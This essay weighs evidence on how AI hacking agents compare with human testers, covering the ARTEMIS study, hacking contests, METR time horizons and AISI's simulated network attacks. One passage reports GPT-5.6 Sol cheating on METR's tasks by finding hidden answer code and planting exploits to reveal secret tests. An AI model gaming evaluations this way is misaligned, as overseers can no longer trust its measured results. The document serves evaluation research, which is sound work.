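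Lin and colleagues tested whether the agent lacked the skill to exploit flaws it had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version hints about four of these flaws at five levels of detail, from a detailed description down to the name of the machine. It found the right flaw in 8 of 20 attempts, and found each of the four at least once. They conclude that it struggled more with noticing flaws than with exploiting them. This is little help to an attacker who has no hints to give, but it suggests that a better model or scaffold could improve the results quickly.

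The scaffold made a large difference. On the same network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS, 38.6 with Codex and 19.4 with CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of CTF puzzles, it solved 48.6% of the tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. The puzzle results alone would have given no reason to expect such a large difference between the two scaffolds on a real network.

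### How much does "beat nine of ten" prove?

Ten people are a small sample. If they were a random draw from a larger group of testers, the usual exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to nearly 100% for the share of that group the agent would beat. The lower limit is about 56% because, if the agent could beat only 55.5% of the group, there would be just a 2.5% chance that a random ten included nine or more people it could beat. The result is therefore good evidence that the agent was better than the typical tester of this kind, but poor evidence that it belonged in the top tenth. For the cheaper run, which beat five of ten, the interval is 19% to 81%.

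Even this range is too narrow, because the ten participants were people who heard about the study and wanted to take part for $2,000, not a random sample. That may have excluded some of the best-paid specialists as well as people with no confidence in their skills. The calculation also treats the agent's score as fixed, although each version of ARTEMIS ran only once. The people in third and fourth place were 5.2 and 9.4 points behind the agent, and one more finding like the Dell password would have put either of them ahead. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for adequately powered statistical tests.

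Entering more agents also raises the chance that one of them places high by luck. If every agent run were exactly as good as a random member of the human group, a single run would have an 18% chance of beating at least nine of the ten people. The best of two runs would have a 32% chance, and the best of eight a 71% chance. Two seems the fairest count here, since the researchers presented the two ARTEMIS runs as their contender and the other six as a comparison. Lin and colleagues also describe designing a second version of the scaffold after studying how one of the human testers had worked. If the scored runs used that version, the agent had in effect been given help from a competitor who knew the same network.

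The effect of time is harder to judge. The people fitted their ten hours into four days, while the agent worked without a break. According to Jones, ARTEMIS was the only contestant still submitting findings after eight and a half hours, and only one person got past eight hours. Most commercial penetration tests last one or two weeks, and a longer test might have favoured either the people, who were better at deepening an intrusion, or the agent, which doesn't get tired. The overall winner had also done a good deal of research on the network before receiving a virtual machine, which probably helped.

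None of the participants had to avoid detection, because the IT department knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked. This applied to people and agents alike, so it may not have changed the ranking much, but the results show only how well they could find flaws, not whether a real attack on the university would have succeeded. Jones, one of the researchers, goes further than the paper when he writes that ARTEMIS succeeded in a "hardened" environment "without human oversight". Nobody directed the agent, but someone was always watching it, and several of its best findings were default passwords that had not been changed.

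### Palisade's contests and the choice of denominator

Public hacking contests avoid the problem of small samples. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran AI tracks at two of them in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes the results. Outside teams could enter their own agents, because the organisers suspected that laboratories were underestimating their agents when testing them in-house.

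The first contest, AI vs. Humans, had 20 puzzles in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The organisers chose puzzles that an agent could solve on its own computer, and set the difficulty so that an older agent of theirs would solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19. The best agent came 20th, in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 that solved anything. The leading human teams were just as fast as the agents, which their players attributed to years of experience and knowledge of the standard techniques.

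A week later, some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger contest with 62 challenges, about two-thirds of which required the agent to interact with another machine. The best agent, CAI from the Spanish company Alias Robotics, solved 20 challenges and came 859th. Petrov and Volkov report this as the top 10% of all teams and the top 21% of active ones, rounding both figures down slightly.

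| Agent | Solved, of 62 | Place | Among 8,129 registered teams | Among 3,994 teams that solved something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 | 859 | Top 10.6% | Top 21.5% |
| Palisade, Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 | Top 30.7% | Top 62.5% |
| Palisade, Aider | 3 | 2,953 | Top 36.3% | Top 73.9% |
| Palisade, React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 | Top 39.4% | Top 80.1% |

An agent that solved 2 challenges out of 62 could truthfully claim to have beaten 60% of the field, because more than half of the registered teams solved nothing. Many of them probably never started. (Palisade's agents did badly for a dull reason, which is that their scaffolds weren't designed to work with other machines.)

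The smaller denominator isn't quite right either, because it leaves out teams that tried and failed, which a fair comparison should include, along with teams that never took part. The organisers of a later contest, NeuroGrid, counted the two groups separately. Of the 1,337 human teams that registered, 958 attempted a challenge and 441 solved at least one. If Cyber Apocalypse was at all similar, the fairest figure for CAI lies somewhere between the top 10.6% and the top 21.5%. Even that figure would count a team that worked all week the same as one that spent an hour.

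Rankings also depend on when they are recorded. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), the CAI team's own account, reports that the team switched the agent off after three hours, when it was 22nd. It then fell to 859th because the human teams kept playing. The final place therefore understates what CAI could have done, but 22nd overstates it, since agents start quickly and many people hadn't yet started.

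In an industrial control systems contest run by the security company Dragos, CAI was briefly first and finished sixth out of more than 1,200 teams. Its makers stopped it halfway through the 48-hour contest, but it had already gone almost four hours without scoring. They claim that it reached 10,000 points 37% faster than elite human teams, but that figure is based on an average that includes one very slow team. CAI reached that score about ten minutes before the fastest human team, a lead of about 3% over nearly five and a half hours.

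The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* gives both of CAI's percentages for Cyber Apocalypse, but its headline leaves out how many teams the agents were compared with. The fair conclusion is that by early 2025 a good agent could beat most people who enter public contests, and could keep up with very strong teams on a set of puzzles that suited it. The ranking includes both experts and beginners, so a percentile is weak evidence of how an agent would do against professionals.

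### NeuroGrid had people on both sides

Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, held a 72-hour contest called NeuroGrid in November 2025. It had 36 challenges in nine fields. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, published in March 2026, compares the 958 human teams that attempted at least one challenge with 120 "AI-agent" teams that did the same.

The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams. The ratio fell to 2.84 among the top 25% of teams, 2.3 among the top 10% and 1.69 among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32.

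The company also reports that AI teams solved 27% of challenges and human teams 16%, a factor of only 1.7 rather than 3.2. Those percentages cover only teams that solved at least one challenge. Including the teams that tried and solved nothing, which were far more common on the human side, raises the factor to about 2.7. The rest of the difference seems to come from how Hack The Box averages. It calculates a ratio for each challenge and then takes the mean of the ratios, so hard challenges that hardly anyone solved have a lot of influence. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 50% of the time and human teams 40%, while on another the rates are 5% and 1%. The ratios are 1.25 and 5, so their mean is about 3.1, although the AI teams solved only a third more overall.

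Hack The Box interprets the narrowing gap as a sign that elite humans "match AI on capability". Some of the narrowing is unavoidable, because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges. If the top human teams solve 60%, even a perfect AI team solves only 1.67 times as many. The top AI group is also small, with only six teams if Hack The Box took the top 5% of each side separately.

The human team's overall win is also weaker evidence than it looks. There were eight times as many human teams as AI teams, and a bigger group tends to have a better best member. If the two groups had been equally good, a human team would still have won 89% of the time. However, the winner led by four challenges, and according to Hack The Box there were three challenges no AI team solved, so people could solve some problems that the AI teams could not.

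These results compare people with people who have AI. The AI teams connected their models to the contest through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking models to outside tools, with a human in the loop. Hack The Box's chief executive writes in the foreword that the benefits depended on how well practitioners could direct the agents and check their output, which is a much larger role than safety oversight. A team might have left its agent to run unattended, or might have had an expert choosing every line of attack. The published figures don't separate these cases, so they can't show what an agent would do alone, which one needs to know to judge whether an unskilled criminal could use it.

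The median AI team was 43% faster than the median human team on a given challenge, and in the top 5%, AI teams were about four times as fast. Human skill could explain part of this pattern, since the people in the best AI teams may have been very good. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, a summary of the same contest, reports that among all teams that solved something, AI teams were slightly slower on average. Both findings can be true if AI teams solved more of the long, difficult challenges.

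### How much does a human helper add?

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the agent's work from its helper's. The researchers held a 24-hour contest on a university campus with 17 new challenges, so no solutions existed for a model to have memorised. Of the 41 contestants they studied, most were undergraduates, 17 had never played in a CTF before, and only three counted as experts. The researchers gave all 41 access to an AI chat assistant, so the human baseline included some AI help.

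Alongside the people, the researchers ran four agent scaffolds with three Claude models each. The best of the twelve combinations, a company's private scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges without help. Its 4,900 points would have earned second place, and its model fees were $96. The worst combination solved one challenge. With Sonnet 4.5, the four scaffolds solved between 3 and 12 challenges.

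Tang and colleagues then asked the private scaffold's developers to return to the five challenges it had failed and give it occasional help. It solved two more and reached 5,700 points, enough for first place. On one of them, the agent had kept trying to run a program that needed a screen, on a machine without one, until its budget ran out. A person told it to read the code instead, gave it a password list that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the program. The 800 extra points must have come from one easy challenge, worth 300, and one medium challenge, worth 500, so the help got the agent unstuck but didn't lead it to solve any of the hardest challenges. The developers also knew by then which challenges the agent had failed, an advantage the student teams didn't have.

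In this contest, a few hints made a difference of one place in the ranking. There is no way to tell how much difference help made in NeuroGrid, where it may have been much more extensive.

### Newer results and older models

In January 2026, Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reported on ten websites with flaws copied from real companies. An experienced penetration tester first solved all ten to check that they were fair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine, mostly for less than $1 per success. When the researchers gave the agents the whole domain to search instead of one website at a time, the agents found fewer flaws and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents moved between sites without following up their best leads, whereas the human tester narrowed the search as promising signs appeared.

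Wiz also had an agent help investigate a real break-in at one of its customers. The agent found nothing after an hour and about 500 tool calls. A human investigator then found the cause, an administration page with a default password, in about five minutes. The two started with different information, though. The researchers had given the agent three directories from an earlier search, and it focused on those. The human had watched the agent fail there and ran a new search with a list of paths almost six times as long.

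*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at RAND in the spring of 2026 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the newest models in any of these comparisons. In an earlier experiment, RAND had given people up to eight hours to solve a set of CTF challenges with the help of the leading chatbots of August 2025. Even people with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder ones. In the Claude Code scaffold, the 2026 models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, with simple instructions and a person on hand only to restart stuck processes. The whole set cost less than $20.

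That is a very large change in less than a year, but two things changed at once. The models were newer, and they were acting as agents instead of giving advice. One model also used progress that another had left on a target, so not every success started from scratch. The people were novices and technically minded users, not professional attackers. The study shows that an agent can give beginners abilities they used to lack, but it can't show how the agent would compare with the ten testers at Stanford.

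All the other comparisons used models that are now well behind the best. ARTEMIS ran on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and others of that generation, and Palisade's contests took place before GPT-5 existed. None of them included Claude Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, which did well on browser exploits. These newer models would probably score higher, and the weaknesses with graphical interfaces that Lin and colleagues saw may already have shrunk. But we can't estimate how ARTEMIS would rank today from the progress in models alone, because the agents that failed at Stanford mostly failed through refusals, early stopping and poor scaffolds, which don't improve at the same pace as a model's knowledge of security.

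It is also getting harder to find people working without AI to compare the agents with. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, from August 2026, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in its latest contest for company security staff had registered an account for an AI agent. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of flags, but that figure leaves out answers that people got from an AI and submitted themselves, so AI's true contribution could be much larger. If an agent finishes tenth in such a contest, most of the nine teams ahead of it were probably using agents too.

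## Can human working time serve as the yardstick?

Contest organisers have to find new opponents for each generation of agents, and fewer of those people now work without AI. Evaluators can avoid this by timing people on a set of tasks once and reusing those times for every later model. They can then estimate an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), mainly for software work, and others have since applied it to hacking.

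### How to calculate a time horizon

The evaluators first pay skilled people to attempt each task and record how long the successful attempts take. If several people succeed, METR uses the geometric mean of their times, which is less affected by one very slow person than the ordinary average is. For people who take one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is about 3.7.

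The evaluators then run the agent on each task, usually six to eight times, and record only whether it passes. Next they fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Using the logarithm means assuming that going from 10 to 20 minutes makes as much difference as going from 10 to 20 hours. Finally, they read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The curve is

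p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, is the amount by which the logarithm of the odds of success falls each time the task length doubles.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.7. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing this by the slope gives about 1.98, which is the number of times the 50% horizon must be halved to reach the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 60/2^1.98, or about 15 minutes.

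| Human time for the task | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 89% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% |

An agent with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1.4 would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, so two agents with equal 50% horizons can differ a lot in reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The formula also gives a 99% horizon of 38 seconds for the agent in the example, but that number is unreliable. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length.

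Even the 50% figure is rough. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The figure measures how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for the time an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

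### Whose working time?

An agent's time horizon depends as much on the human working times for the tasks as on the agent's performance. If the evaluators' figures for those times are too short, the agent's horizon will be too short as well.

| Source of the human time | Main problem | Likely effect on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First team to solve the task in a contest | It is the fastest of many | Too short |
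| Median solver in a contest | Leaves out those who failed, but may include breaks | Either way |
| Paid professionals | Leaves out failures, but the people are new to the task | Either way |
| Expert guess | Nobody has done the task under timed conditions | Either way, but probably too long for the longest tasks |

Timing a task by its first solver instead of its median solver can make it look much shorter. In a March analysis of its own statistics, METR (2026) found that about 80% of individual timings by its paid professionals were within a factor of three of a task's true length. If contestants varied by the same amount, the fastest of 100 would typically need about a seventh of the median time, so a puzzle that takes the median solver four hours would count as a 35-minute puzzle. Contestants in an open contest probably vary more than that, which would widen the gap.

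Petrov and Volkov used median times to calculate a horizon from Cyber Apocalypse, the contest in which the best agent came 859th. They timed each participant from first opening a puzzle's files to submitting the flag, which would include any time spent asleep or on another puzzle. On the other hand, only people who solved a puzzle have a solving time, and those who solve hard puzzles are mostly the strongest contestants, so hard puzzles look shorter than they would be for an ordinary contestant.

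Petrov and Volkov estimated that agents had a 50% chance of solving puzzles that take a median participant about an hour. But the graph they cite for this uses the times of the top 1% of teams, and its curve crosses 50% at 1.3 hours, the 78 minutes that The Decoder reports. They found that the estimate stayed at a similar order of magnitude whichever share of the teams they treated as experts. "About an hour" is therefore a reasonable rough figure for the agents entered in March 2025, but not a limit on what agents could do then, because the best one ran for only three hours and the others had unsuitable scaffolds. Petrov and Volkov also write that agents can "reliably" solve puzzles of up to an hour, which overstates a 50% success rate at that length.

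Times from paid professionals are more reliable because evaluators can watch them work. The professionals METR used had about five years' experience on average, though the security specialists had less than the software engineers. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR counts only the times of successful attempts. On longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeed, so Kwa and colleagues expect the measured times for those tasks to be too short.

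Lack of context makes people take longer. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Adding simple comments to ten files, for example, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The contractors' times predicted the agents' results better than the maintainers' times did.

When a task has no usable human time, evaluators use an expert's guess. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR did this for 29% of its 228 tasks. METR found in its March analysis that about 80% of such guesses were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could easily take two hours or thirty-two. The longest listed times are also more likely to be overestimates. METR's rough correction for errors in task length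 lowered the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

Estimates of human working time can be imprecise. For The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network attack, reports from March 2026 put the time a human expert would need at about 14 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April, puts it at 20 hours, about 43% more, and does not explain the difference. The two estimates are close by the standards of METR's guesses. But if evaluators raised every human time in a test by 43%, every agent's horizon would also rise by 43%, or about half a doubling, without any agent getting better.

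### How fast is the cyber horizon growing?

AISI calculates its horizons from its "narrow cyber suite", a set of self-contained tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. It uses an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would almost triple it in a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make the horizon almost six times as long in a year. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, leaves open whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

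The suite was too easy to settle the question. Its longest task takes 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and without the limit it always solved the sixth. Because the models failed so rarely, their horizons could be far longer than 12 hours. AISI had also timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks, with few timings for the six longest.

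Doubling times are more trustworthy than the horizons. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every horizon is twice as long too, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. Leaving out any one model moved AISI's estimate of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. Such similar results from two different sets of tasks are good evidence that progress was fast.

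But the doubling time is wrong if errors in the human times grow with task length, and the longest tasks have the fewest timings. The doubling time also depends on the token limit. AISI's July study of computing budgets found that raising the limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve. No post AISI had listed by late October 2026 includes a newer doubling time for cyber tasks.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly harder for AI than tasks taking about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of METR's tasks don't involve hacking, so difficulty in AISI's suite may level off over a different range of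 times, or not at all. If it levels off over the same range, models would have seemed to improve faster than they really did as they passed through that range.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used its usual suite of tasks, which covers software engineering, machine learning and some cybersecurity but is not a test of hacking. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

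| How METR counts cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The gap is so large because only a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%, and METR had no data left for several of them after discarding the cheating attempts. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believed that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

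Counting the cheating as success is the least defensible choice. If a person took 20 hours to write a program and the agent passed by extracting the answer, the agent did a different task, and nobody knows how long that task would take a person. Counting it as failure may underrate the model, which might also have been able to do the work honestly. The cheating is itself evidence about hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in some of its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, which is a small attack on a computer system. METR's standard rule is right for measuring software work, but it counts that attack as a failure. Evaluators of hacking face the same choice, since AISI found cheating in its cyber tests too.

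### Why a ten-hour horizon is not ten hours of a person's work

Professionals given a certain number of hours do not succeed at half the tasks of that length, so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours is not equivalent to a professional who has ten hours to work. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to their own paid professionals, who could spend up to eight hours on a task, and got a horizon of only about 1.5 hours. They think this is too low, because their payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to the next task. Still, on METR's tasks a ten-hour agent might well beat a professional with ten hours.

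An agent might do much worse on other tasks than on METR's, which are self-contained, can be marked by a program, and rarely punish a single mistake. Their environments also change little unless the agent changes them, whereas an administrator of a company network may close the account an intruder is using.

The choice of tasks matters even within METR's suite. About 15% of the tasks are public, and removing them cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of machine learning tasks. The differences between fields are far larger. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. If that ratio held for the ten-hour agent, its horizon would be only 6 to 15 minutes when working through a graphical interface, which is where ARTEMIS got stuck on the Stanford network.

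Ten hours is also the time a newcomer would need. If the ratio between METR's contractors and maintainers applied, someone who already knew the system could do the same work in between 33 minutes and two hours. That ratio comes from a few problems in one code base, so the exact numbers mean little for hacking. But an employee who turns against their company, or a spy who has been in a network for months, has this kind of advantage over both an outside professional and an agent with no knowledge of the network.

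The horizon can also make agents look less dangerous than they are. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could do them at the same time. A lot of hacking consists of separate problems like these, such as checking thousands of machines for the same few mistakes. In a ten-hour working day, one person could do ten one-hour checks, while someone with enough money could run a thousand copies of an agent with a one-hour horizon, each on its own check. Roughly half of those checks would succeed, but the agent's horizon would still be one hour.

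Running many copies on the same task helps less. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solves each of the remaining tasks half the time, eight attempts per task would raise the share of tasks solved from 50% to about 67%. The share would rise to more than 99% if every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success.

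Agents also fail at different things than people do, and their occasional failures on very easy tasks distort the horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon almost doubled after the change, to over two hours. An attack with dozens of steps includes many easy ones, and failing any of them can end the attack if the agent cannot recover.

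## What do break-ins to simulated company networks show?

A cyber range tests whether an agent can complete every step of a long attack, including the easy ones. Engineers usually build a network of virtual machines, add accounts, files and services, and plant vulnerabilities that form a route to a final target. The UK AI Security Institute starts the agent just after an attacker has gained access to the network, so its ranges don't test choosing a victim or getting in. Its first ranges also had no security staff or defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

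Engineers who build an attack route into a simulated network know its steps in advance, so they can give partial credit. They usually report the average number of steps completed and the share of runs that reach the final target.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, starting with exploring the network and ending with taking it over completely. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens per run. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across all ten, so its seven incomplete runs averaged about 18 steps, a little over halfway.

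The same model succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level CTF tasks, which test one skill at a time. Small failure rates compound over a chain of 32 steps. If all the steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the run, a model would have to pass each step 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its runs, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. A model can therefore finish a range twice as often without a comparable leap in any one skill.

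A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on AISI's May results. That is twice the earlier version's rate, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 runs.

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck on the office computers that come before the industrial equipment, so AISI learned little about how well it could attack the equipment itself. In May, the newer version finished 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished none.

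In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks if somebody first gave it access. AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, and it planned to build simulated networks with active monitoring, security software, and staff or systems that respond to an attack.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results of a much harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a US security company that had also built ranges for AISI's earlier research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Nobody planted a route to the target. According to the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6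 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to test whether a model could find and exploit a route that the network's designers had tried not to leave.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that the network has three separate Active Directory forests, called corporate, management and R&D. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for controlling accounts and permissions on Windows networks. Each forest has its own administrators, so an attacker who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines.

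The agent started on a computer with the usual hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details for any of the company's Windows domains. AISI told it only to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the built-in Administrator account in the research domain. Some Windows login procedures accept the hash in place of the password, so whoever has this one can control the domain's Windows machines.

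| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, come from the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* gives only the five-hour figure and mentions in the same sentence that the test took five months to build. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that these two figures compare the work of passing a test with the work of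 building it. Neither figure is the time a human attacker would need.

Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate above about 74%, the lower limit of the usual 95% interval. At that limit, the chance of twelve successes in a row is about 2.5% (0.735¹² ≈ 0.025). For GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes in eleven runs, the limit is about 72%.

These intervals apply only to further attacks on Zero Energy. If a model relies on one weakness in this network, it may find the same weakness in every run, and a hundred more runs would not show whether it could break into other networks. If we count networks instead of runs, each model has one success in one attempt. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all company networks with similar protection, the 95% interval for the share of those networks that the model could break into would run from 2.5% to 100%.

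AISI was particularly struck that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. In doing so, the models drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier ranges. But those ranges had planted routes, which reduced the need for original research, so some of the difference may come from the ranges rather than the models. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the same network the Astra models faced suggests that the models account for a good part of the difference.

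Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI, which built the test, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The result is good evidence that progress has been faster than specialists expected, but it doesn't show how much faster, because AISI can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. It also doesn't show how the leading laboratories rank, because AISI has yet to publish Zero Energy results for any other company's models. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the tests show the Astra models to be far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, but Mythos Preview might solve Zero Energy too.

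### Which way do the test conditions push the result?

AISI published a long list of limitations. Some make the result an overestimate of what the models could do to a real company with similar protection, while others make it an underestimate.

| Condition of the test | As a guide to real attacks, the result is |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Too high for ordinary customers, but not for someone who can avoid the safeguards |
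| Nobody responding to alerts | Too high |
| Unintended inside access | Too high for an attack from outside |
| Some Windows protections off, older updates | Too high |
| Narrow goal | Too high for a complete theft or ransom |
| Small network without cloud services or real users | Uncertain |
| Limited budget and scaffold, no human help | Too low |
| No internet access | Probably too low |

Tests with the safeguards off measure the model's skill better, but they are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do, as Wang and colleagues' runs with OpenAI's filters on had shown. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. According to Thesis9, OpenAI reserves a more permissive version, still monitored, for approved security users in a programme called Daybreak.

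The lack of defenders probably matters most. Zero Energy had automatic security software, an improvement on the earlier ranges, but no person or AI system that investigated alerts and threw the intruder out. As an invented example, suppose an attack includes 100 actions that defenders might notice, and each has a 1% chance of ending the attack. The intruder would get through all of them 37% of the time. With a 3% chance per action, that falls to 5%. So 12 successes in 12 runs without defenders are compatible with frequent failure against a competent security team.

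There is some evidence that stealth has improved less than other skills. In September, Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on short tasks in three areas. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. Its success rate in evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol. These rates are rough because there were only 22 tasks in total. Still, a model that fails about half of its evasion tasks would probably be noticed within 15 hours on a closely monitored network.

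*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by Alias Robotics, the company behind the CAI agent, makes a stronger claim for automatic defence. It reports that a defender that closed ports and changed network rules during an attack cut the attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. The company uses this result to promote its own software, and the result doesn't show how the defender would do against GPT-6.2 Astra. But it does make it plausible that an active response would change the outcome on Zero Energy.

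The unintended access came from a mistake in the network's router settings. A model could fake connections so that they seemed to come from inside the network, then use them to reach protected services and the domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts. The designers had expected an attacker to take over an outward-facing machine first. Mathur reports that AISI describes the models' actual starting position as "assumed compromise", though the models still had no login details. The result is therefore weak evidence about breaking into a company from outside, but much better evidence about what happens after an employee has opened a malicious attachment. AISI plans to test the two situations separately in the next version of the range and to isolate the network's parts more strictly.

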